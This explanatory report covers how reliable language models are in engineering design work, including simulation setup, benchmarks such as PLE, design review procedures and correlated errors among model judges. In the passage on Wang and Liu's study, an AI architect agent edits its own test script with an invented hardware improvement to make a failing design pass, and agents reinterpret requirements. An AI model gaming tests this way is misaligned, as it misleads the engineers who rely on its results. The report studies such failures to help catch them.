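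A missing rule can do more harm than a wrong constant. If an optimiser scored controllers for the runaway plant only on their response to a new target, it would choose the one that cancels the unstable pole. A more powerful search would find the same controller sooner.

Asking a language model to review its own formulas is weak protection. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn industrial planning problems into code for an optimiser. Code that ran but misstated the problem was more common than code that failed to run. Three rounds of self-review corrected 66.7% of the failures to run but only 21.4% of the misstatements. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and now old model, so the percentages are out of date. The difference still makes sense, because only a failure to run produces an error message.

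*VeriSimpl* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) makes misstatements easier to see by turning each rule into concrete cases. In one example, a warehouse can hold 200,000 units, but the code wrongly divides this by 10,000 and sets the limit at 20. The optimiser produces cases with 19, 20 and 21 units in stock, and the language model judges from the original description whether each is allowed. It accepts all three, but the code forbids 21, which exposes the mistake. An engineer can do the same by asking the optimiser for one design just inside each limit and one just outside it.

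When GPT-4o's code passed every test of this kind, it was right 91.5% of the time on average, compared with 65.5% overall. Only about a third of the correct programs passed every test, so a failed test is a reason to look again but doesn't prove there is an error. The method also can't test a rule that the code leaves out, and it misses errors when the model misreads the description in the same way twice. A checklist is more useful for catching omissions. *OptArgus* (2026) lists common ones, such as missing conservation rules, missing starting or final conditions, and limits that everyone in the business takes for granted.

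### Assumptions that nobody states

Some assumptions never become formulas because nobody realises there is a choice to make. In an example from *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), someone asks a language model to simulate a cube under uniaxial compression, meaning pressure along one direction only. The model returns 193 lines of code for a 10-millimetre steel cube with its base fixed in every direction, although the request mentioned neither steel nor the base. A fixed base stops the cube from bulging near the bottom, so the stress there is no longer uniaxial. When a separate step makes the agent collect missing information first, its questions cover seven points, including whether the base should be free to spread sideways.

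Even an agent that tries to record its assumptions can miss the simulator's own defaults. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026), an agent built a simulation of water pushing oil through rock and logged its assumptions. The log omitted how the fluids' density changes with pressure, because the agent had used the simulator's default without considering it. Another agent then rebuilt the simulation from a technical report on it and assumed constant density. Both simulations ran without errors, but the water sank beneath the oil much faster in the rebuilt one.

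They suggest fixing this with a checklist of the choices a simulator makes by default. The agent has to log each choice or ask the user to confirm it. Writing the checklist takes some work for each simulator, but an engineer can reuse it on every later project.

### Letting fixed code build the simulation

A checklist still relies on the model to write the correct input. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, give much of that work to ordinary code. They simulate the storage of carbon dioxide underground with GEOS, a program that calculates how fluids flow through rock and how the rock deforms. They describe four ways in which a model's input can fail:

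1. The simulator can't use it, for instance because it refers to an object that doesn't exist.
2. Each part is valid, but the parts contradict one another or the request.
3. A correction breaks something that worked. In one case, rewriting the whole file to remove some warnings also removed the event that drove the solver, and the simulation ended before its first step.
4. The simulation finishes, and an error in the input goes unnoticed.

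In their system, the language model interprets the request and extracts the values in it. It also chooses how to represent the geometry, writes any part of the input that no fixed rule covers, and proposes a small repair if a run fails. Fixed code converts units, connects the parts of the input and calculates quantities that depend on others. It then checks the input and the results.

Underground pressure is an example of why such calculations suit fixed code. At a depth of 2,000 metres, the pressure is about 19.7 megapascals in fresh water with a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and about 21.7 megapascals in brine with a density of 1,100. A well that draws fluid out must be at a lower pressure than the rock around it, so a well pressure set to a round 20 megapascals would work with the brine but fail with the fresh water. Code that calculates the well pressure from the fluid's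 density avoids this problem, whatever value is common in published examples.

Taverniers and colleagues tested the arrangement on two flow problems, making ten attempts at each problem in each of four configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the input files. Without help, 5 of its 20 files had a valid structure, and none led to an acceptable simulation. With domain grounding (documentation, example files and instructions), all 20 files were valid, but still none led to an acceptable simulation. The grounding had taught the model the format, as retrieval did in the earlier OpenFOAM tests, but the physical conditions it specified were still wrong. Code that repaired structural faults did not produce an acceptable simulation either. When prewritten code also calculated the starting state and well controls, all 20 attempts succeeded.

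The jump from 0 to 20 overstates what an engineer should expect on a new problem. Both test problems had influenced the rules in the code, so the result shows that the code could meet requirements its developers already knew. A separate test used two simple flows in OpenFOAM, and the model was given written guidance but no example files. Fixed code raised the pass rate from 10% to 50% in one case and 60% in the other.

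A rule in the code is also a default, but people can read and test it. If someone uses it outside the conditions its author had in mind, it will produce the same error every time. Taverniers and colleagues therefore expect new physics to need new rules and new checks.

The checks have to cover whether the input matches the request, as well as whether the physics is right. One request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the site until day 3,650. Some generated files injected 5 or 10 kilograms per second and did not stop. At 5 kilograms per second for the whole period, the site would receive more than six times the intended amount. The simulation still passed its mass-balance check, because the amount of gas stored matched the amount injected. Comparing the input with the request exposed the error.

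They also tried a language model as a reviewer, on 12 faulty inputs and 12 sound ones. It found all 12 faults but approved only one of the sound inputs and sent the other 11 to a person. Such a reviewer may catch errors but saves the engineer hardly any work. They left it out of the main system.

### When the simulator itself is wrong

Fixed code can build a perfect input for a simulator that leaves out something important. All simulators simplify, often without affecting a comparison between designs. If a simplification makes every design look half a second faster, the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes when a simplification favours one design over a better one by more than the true difference between them.

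*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell these situations apart. The designs were ways of dividing work among the processors that run a chatbot. Hwang and colleagues made seven alterations to a simulator of such systems, each changing one calculation, for example by leaving out a term or swapping two coordinates. They then looked for pairs of workloads for which the altered simulator ranked the same design best, but the original simulator ranked that design best for only one of the two.

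One alteration to the simulator gave each pair of processors its own network connection, whereas in the specification all data leaving a processor shares one. This made a design that spreads work across processors look too fast, but had no effect on a design that keeps the work in one place. The table shows the time within which 95% of requests finish.

| Workload | Design | Altered simulator | Original simulator |
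|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transfers | Spread the work | 2.83 s | 3.03 s |
| Smaller transfers | Keep it in place | 3.47 s | 3.47 s |
| Larger transfers | Spread the work | 1.65 s | 2.06 s |
| Larger transfers | Keep it in place | 1.82 s | 1.82 s |

With smaller transfers, the predicted lead of 0.64 seconds exceeds the error of 0.20 seconds, so the recommendation to spread the work stands. With larger transfers, the lead falls to 0.17 seconds and the error rises to 0.41 seconds, so keeping the work in place is better.

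Thirteen models attempted 58 such problems three times each. They could read the altered simulator's code, its predictions and the system's specification, but nobody told them that anything had changed. Each model chose one of four designs and then reviewed its choice. The table shows how often some of the models made the right final choice.

| Model | Recommendation sound | Recommendation wrong | Average |
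|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 39% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 49% |
| Always follow the simulator | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The models not shown scored between 51% and 63%. With the original simulator, twelve of the thirteen models scored at least 97%, so most could choose well when the evidence was sound. The best two also chose well when the evidence was flawed, and most of their remaining errors came from abandoning sound recommendations.

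About a quarter of the answers that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the missing shared connection for both workloads in the table above. With larger transfers, it estimated the corrected time at about 2.02 seconds and rightly changed its choice. With smaller transfers, it made no estimate, cited "severe contention" and switched away from the better design. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated 3.03 seconds for the workload with smaller transfers and kept the better design.

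Telling a model to look for flaws mainly made it more likely to reject recommendations, including sound ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told to check the simulator's code against the specification, 166 of its 174 answers identified the flaw, up from 112. The model then rejected 59 of 87 wrong recommendations, up from 34, but kept 60 sound ones, down from 76.

A more specific instruction worked better. In two smaller batches, Hwang and colleagues asked models to compare the flaw's effect on each candidate before deciding. The models then got both workloads right in 74 of 120 pairs, up from 61 with the usual review. An engineer can ask the model to quantify this comparison by estimating how much the simplification changes each design's result and comparing that with the gap between the designs.

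These scores apply to one field and to flaws that a careful reader could find by comparing the code with the specification. A simulator for a new device may omit an effect that is also missing from the specification, and this comparison would not reveal it. The right answers came from the original simulator, which is itself simplified. Only a measurement on real hardware can show whether the design it ranks higher is actually better.

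### Who should decide what

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, divides the analysis of an aircraft's wing spar into 17 units of work and decides separately for each one whether AI takes part and who or what accepts the result. The analysis used a drawing program written by AI only after the program had passed 23 fixed checks. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that a finer mesh would give the same values, so the procedure sent the stress criteria to an engineer instead of passing them. Tan also warns that an engineer's signature shows who accepted a result but doesn't prove that the result is correct.

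The table applies the same approach to a design task.

| Decision | Who decides | What the model can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The engineer | Ask about gaps and contradictions | Programs check only the requirements that someone wrote down, and models tend to fill gaps with common values |
| Assumptions | The engineer, from measurements where possible | List them, including the simulator's defaults | Two reasonable assumptions can lead to different feasible designs |
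| Concept | The engineer, after comparing tuned versions of several | Propose concepts that work on different principles | An optimiser can't look beyond the options in its engineering model, and models tend to keep the first concept that works |
| Parameter values | A scan for one setting, an optimiser for many, and fixed code for values that follow from others | Extract values from the request and suggest ranges | A scan usually costs less than a model's own trials, and fixed code recalculates a value when the conditions change |
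| Checks | Fixed code for whatever it can measure, and the engineer for whether the checks suit the case | Look for contradictions and estimate how a simulator's flaw affects each design | Code applies every hard constraint the same way each time, but it can't notice that one is missing |

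## Judging the finished design

A finished design usually comes with calculations, drawings and a report stating that it meets the brief. A reviewer who starts from the report will mostly check what it covers, but a misapplied pattern tends to fail on something the report leaves out. The steps below therefore begin with the design's assumptions and end with its cost. They are based on ordinary engineering practice and the failures described so far, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on designs from language models.

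### Five steps, in order

Suppose a model has to choose a power cable for a machine that draws 70 amperes. The cable shares a tray with others and crosses a hot room. Tables list the current that each size of cable can carry, but typically for a single circuit in moderate surroundings. If the rules multiply the listed figure by 0.8 for the heat and by 0.7 for the neighbouring cables, a cable listed at 80 amperes may carry only about 45. The 80-ampere figure is correct for the table's conditions, but the cable would overheat in this installation.

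1. List the design's assumptions. For each method, the reviewer writes down what has to be true for it to work and where the brief confirms it. The cable table assumes one circuit and a moderate temperature, and the brief contradicts both. The model can draft the list, but the reviewer should compare it with the notes to the table or the simulator's manual, because a model's own list may omit defaults.
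2. Check every hard constraint. The checks should run on the final files, after the last revision. A constraint that nobody has tested counts as failed until someone tests it. The reviewer should also open the result files, since placeholder values passed the format checks in *Buildrix*.
3. Test the condition most likely to break the borrowed solution. This is usually an assumption that holds in textbook cases and is doubtful here. The test should use the worst value the design could meet in service, such as the hottest day with every cable on the tray fully loaded. (For the runaway plant, it would be a small disturbance followed for ten seconds.) If the simulator leaves out the effect in question, the reviewer needs a separate calculation or real hardware.
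4. Change the problem and compare. The reviewer alters the decisive condition in the brief, asks for new designs in fresh conversations and sees whether they change as they should. This can expose a design that passed the earlier steps by luck.
5. Weigh cost and performance among the designs that remain.

Cost comes last because a misapplied pattern leaves out whatever the decisive condition makes necessary, so it often looks like a bargain. In the example, the cable has to be listed at 125 amperes or more, and the 80-ampere one is cheaper. Any change made to save money sends the design back to step 2, because such changes usually move it closer to a limit.

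### An exam that gives no credit for cheap but unsafe designs

In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar order to scoring. PLE stands for Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a benchmark that Google built with Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write and check tests for AI. Its 85 tasks (30 mechanical, 27 electrical, 18 civil and 10 structural) are jobs an engineering firm could bill for. In one, the agent has to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets without a collision. Each task comes with a project folder, which holds 61 files on average, some of them out of date. The agent receives no feedback on its score.

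Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish, along with an average of 21 yes-or-no criteria for each. One criterion requires a memo to state a corrected subtotal of $1,303,717.70. Claude Opus 5.5 checks the agent's file against each criterion. Criteria about important numbers carry up to ten times the weight of those about presentation.

Han and colleagues call the other 41 tasks co-authored, and the graders for these tasks took more steps to build. An engineer described a job, its limits and a way to check the result. An agent running Claude Opus 5 then collected real standards, drawings and supplier data, and wrote a checking program and a reference design. A second agent attempted the task, usually three times, without seeing the program or the reference design. If the second agent scored too well, the first looked for the shortcut or the easy part and revised the task.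 The reference answers also went through an independent audit. Finally, Mercor's engineers reviewed each task and made it harder where they could.

Most of these programs check about 30 constraints, some hard and the rest soft ones about documents and conventions. The agent also has to list each requirement it applied, with the clause and value, and the program compares this list with the source documents. A reviewer can ask for the same list in step 1.

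The usual score for a co-authored design is

0.4p + 0.6 × G × O′.

Here p is the share of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. O′ measures the design's quality on a scale from 0 for a plain compliant design to 1 for the best possible compliant design.

Suppose no compliant design can cost less than $80,000 and a plain one costs $100,000. Han and colleagues divide the lowest possible cost by the actual cost, which gives 0.8 for the plain design and 0.889 for one costing $90,000. The $90,000 design is 44% of the way from 0.8 to 1, so its O′ is 0.44. If it meets all the constraints, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.44, or about 0.67. If it meets 19 of the 20 constraints but the one it misses is hard, G is 0 and it scores 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38.

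The plain design scores 0.40, only slightly more than the unsafe one. That is acceptable in a benchmark, where partial credit helps distinguish weak models from very weak ones. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a design should instead record the hard constraints separately and never average them with other scores.

### From 91% of the checks to 41% of the designs

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 14 models, with 50.6% on all 85 tasks. Zheng (2026) reports in *91% ≈ 0%?*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, that the model scored 48.3% on the 56 tasks that Google keeps hidden. On the co-authored tasks, the model's designs met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every hard constraint.

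These scores don't estimate how often the model would succeed on ordinary jobs, because the co-authored tasks were revised until another strong model did poorly on them. The gap between 91% and 41.3% is more informative, and it has several possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that small chances of failure compound. If a design has to meet n hard constraints and has an independent 91% chance of meeting each, it meets them all with probability 0.91ⁿ, which is 43% for nine constraints and 39% for ten. Scattered, unrelated mistakes could therefore produce the whole gap. Han and colleagues don't report how many constraints are hard or how often the hard ones fail, so this calculation can't show whether they do.

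The constraints are also coupled, so a change made to satisfy one can break another. In one of Zheng's examples, the designer of a cooling system chooses a narrower pipe to save material. At the same flow, the pressure lost to friction is roughly inversely proportional to the fifth power of the pipe's diameter, so going from 100 to 80 millimetres about triples it. The old pump may no longer deliver enough water, and the heat exchanger may then fail to remove enough heat. In another example, an agent moves a cable tray to avoid a collision, which lengthens the cables. If a 50-metre cable loses 2.8% of its voltage and the limit is 3%, a 6-metre detour raises the loss to 3.1%, and the design now fails a voltage check that it correctly passed before the move.

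Misapplied patterns can also cause such failures. The published results don't separate the causes, but a reviewer of a single design often can. If a check passed on an earlier version and fails on the final one, a later change probably broke it, and the designer can fix it by solving the linked quantities together and rerunning the checks. If the method's assumptions were false from the start, as with the cable table, the designer needs a different method.

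A model's average score doesn't reliably predict how good any one of its designs will be. When Claude Opus 5.5 attempted the same task three times with the same agent software, its best and worst scores differed by 15.4 points on average. In 105 of 595 combinations of task and software, the difference was at least 30 points. An engineer therefore has to repeat the acceptance checks for each new design, even when the same model did well on the last one.

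### Testing a design by changing the problem

Suppose the model had chosen a cable listed at 135 amperes. On the shared tray in the hot room, that cable is allowed to carry 135 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 76 amperes, so it passes. The model may have calculated this, or it may choose a generous size by default. To find out, the reviewer changes the brief so that the tray holds more cables and the factor for neighbouring cables falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The same cable is then allowed to carry only 54 amperes, and a correct design needs one listed at 175 or more.

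The old design must fail on the altered problem. Emptying the tray would be a poor test because the 135-ampere cable would still be safe, and a model could reasonably keep it. Similarly, a correct controller for the unstable plant also stabilises the stable one, so a model that proposed it for both would not have shown whether it took the difference into account.

One unchanged answer could be a slip, so the reviewer runs the altered brief five times in separate conversations. Suppose a model that takes the condition into account would change the design in at least 80% of runs. The chance that it leaves the design unchanged in all five runs is then at most 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Five unchanged designs are therefore strong evidence that the condition has little or no influence on the model's answer.

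Mixed results are harder to interpret. A model that changes the design in 80% of runs on average has about a 0.7% chance of changing it at most once in five runs, about a 6% chance of changing it at most twice, and about a 26% chance of changing it at most three times. Three changes in five runs are therefore consistent with a model that usually adapts, so the reviewer needs more runs.

The 80% is an assumption. A model that adapted its design in only half its runs would still produce five unchanged designs about 3% of the time. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, although all five use the same brief. If the altered line is buried in an attachment, every run may miss it for the same reason. Stating the new condition plainly near the start of the brief makes this less likely.

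The original brief needs several runs, as with the teaching processor. A changed design also has to be correct. Choosing a cable listed at 150 amperes would show that the model had reacted to the fuller tray, but the cable could carry only 60 amperes there.

If the design stays the same in all five runs, the original may still be safe, since it passed the direct tests. But the reviewer now knows that the model did not base the design on the decisive condition, so anything that depends on that condition and that the tests did not measure needs a separate calculation.

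This comparison works even when nobody knows the correct design. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a model that asserts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. Similarly, if a model explains that a fuller tray needs a larger cable and then specifies the same minimum cable size for both trays, either the explanation or one of the sizes is wrong.

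*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, looks for inconsistency in much simpler tasks, using 544 elementary prompts in related groups of four. One prompt asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to answer every prompt in a group correctly on every attempt.

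Part of that fall is expected because a group gives a model more chances to fail. Kelly and colleagues also built the groups from prompts that at least one of five earlier models had answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images, which has little to do with borrowed solutions. The benchmark supports using variants, because one correct answer evidently overstates how reliable a model is on close variants of the question. It doesn't measure how often an engineering design would fail the changed-problem test.

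### Asking a model to review the design

A language model can review a design within minutes, but it may approve the design too readily or object to it for the wrong reasons. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Grounding SWE-Agent Decisions in Architecture-0 Design*, saw both errors in reviews of early designs for software systems, which can fail by exceeding limits on memory, delay or cost. They had the same model propose a design as the architect and review it as the auditor.

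When the auditor had neutral instructions and only text to work from, it tended to praise the general direction and describe serious shortages as "future optimization points". Telling it to be adversarial stopped the polite agreement. But on problems with several interacting limits, the two roles then settled on designs that were arithmetically consistent but that no real system could achieve. On textbook problems with one explicit limit, the auditor found the difficulty under either set of instructions.

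Letting the agents write and run their own tests created a further problem. One design missed a 500-millisecond limit by 50 milliseconds. The architect added an invented hardware improvement to the test script, the test passed, and the auditor accepted the result. Reviewers should therefore never rely on a test that the designing agent can edit.

Wang and Liu next gave the calculations to a program that the agents couldn't change. In 45 trials, the agents no longer faked the physical figures or the tests, but in seven they reinterpreted the requirement. One brief called for a database to confirm 100,000 updates a second, which the available machine could not do. The agent's design confirmed the updates in temporary memory and sent the database only 8,000 a second. The program passed the design because it was feasible, even though it no longer did what the brief required. Comparing the design's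 stated requirements with the original brief, line by line, would catch this.

Auditors also invented objections in these trials. They made serious errors in 10 of the 45, and nine of those errors led to a wrong verdict. One system was meant to handle 500 requests a second at first. The auditor tested it at 50,000, saw it fail, and declared the project impossible. In a small follow-up, Wang and Liu required the auditor to cite evidence for each objection. It still made errors in four runs out of five, compared with three before. It cited real warnings from the program but exaggerated their importance.

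Wang and Liu tested stricter limits on the auditor's role using four well-known design problems. They barred the auditor from adding loads or acceptance criteria beyond those in the brief, and GPT-4o's correct verdicts rose from 9 out of 12 to 12 out of 12. This shows that the limits removed false alarms, but not that the auditor could still find a real fault, because all four problems had a workable solution and an auditor that approved everything would also have scored 12. All the models in the study are also old by now.

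Models do better at marking when someone else has already decided what to look for. In PLE, when Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 marked the same work, they agreed on 95.5% of the individual criteria, though both slightly favored their own output. But checking whether a memo contains a particular subtotal is much easier than checking whether a design depends on an unstated assumption.

### When several models agree

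Asking models from several developers to judge a design can catch errors that a single model would miss, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek on 1,125 questions from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The models tended to do well and badly on the same kinds of problem. On four of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals, all four models made the same mistake. Song and colleagues expect a majority vote among models to help little on questions like these. They suggest, but did not test, that similar pretraining data may explain the overlap, which would mean the models share some learned defaults.

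Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two independent judges each erred in 8% of cases, both would err in 0.64%. At 7.7 times that rate, both would err in about 5%, so the second judge would be wrong in roughly three out of five cases where the first was wrong.

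Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group is worth. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The correlation among the three models was 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. This figure does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

Choosing a model from another developer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. In the later tests by Hossain and colleagues, the developer hardly mattered. The average correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different developers and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker models to the six strong ones raised the independent evidence from the equivalent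 of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the vote of all eleven was right in 91.5% of cases, while a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right in 93.3%.

These judges compared pairs of chatbot answers, so the numbers may not apply to design reviews. But if a familiar solution dominates the text that every developer trains models on, several models may well propose it and others may well approve it.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of cases with trusted answers. An engineer could do this with ten past designs, five sound and five with a known fault of the kind in question, and record how many faults each model finds and how many sound designs it rejects. A model that approves or rejects all ten is no use as a reviewer. One that does better can suggest which assumption to test in step 3. The engineer can ask it to name the condition, predict what will go wrong and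 give a calculation or simulation that would confirm the prediction.
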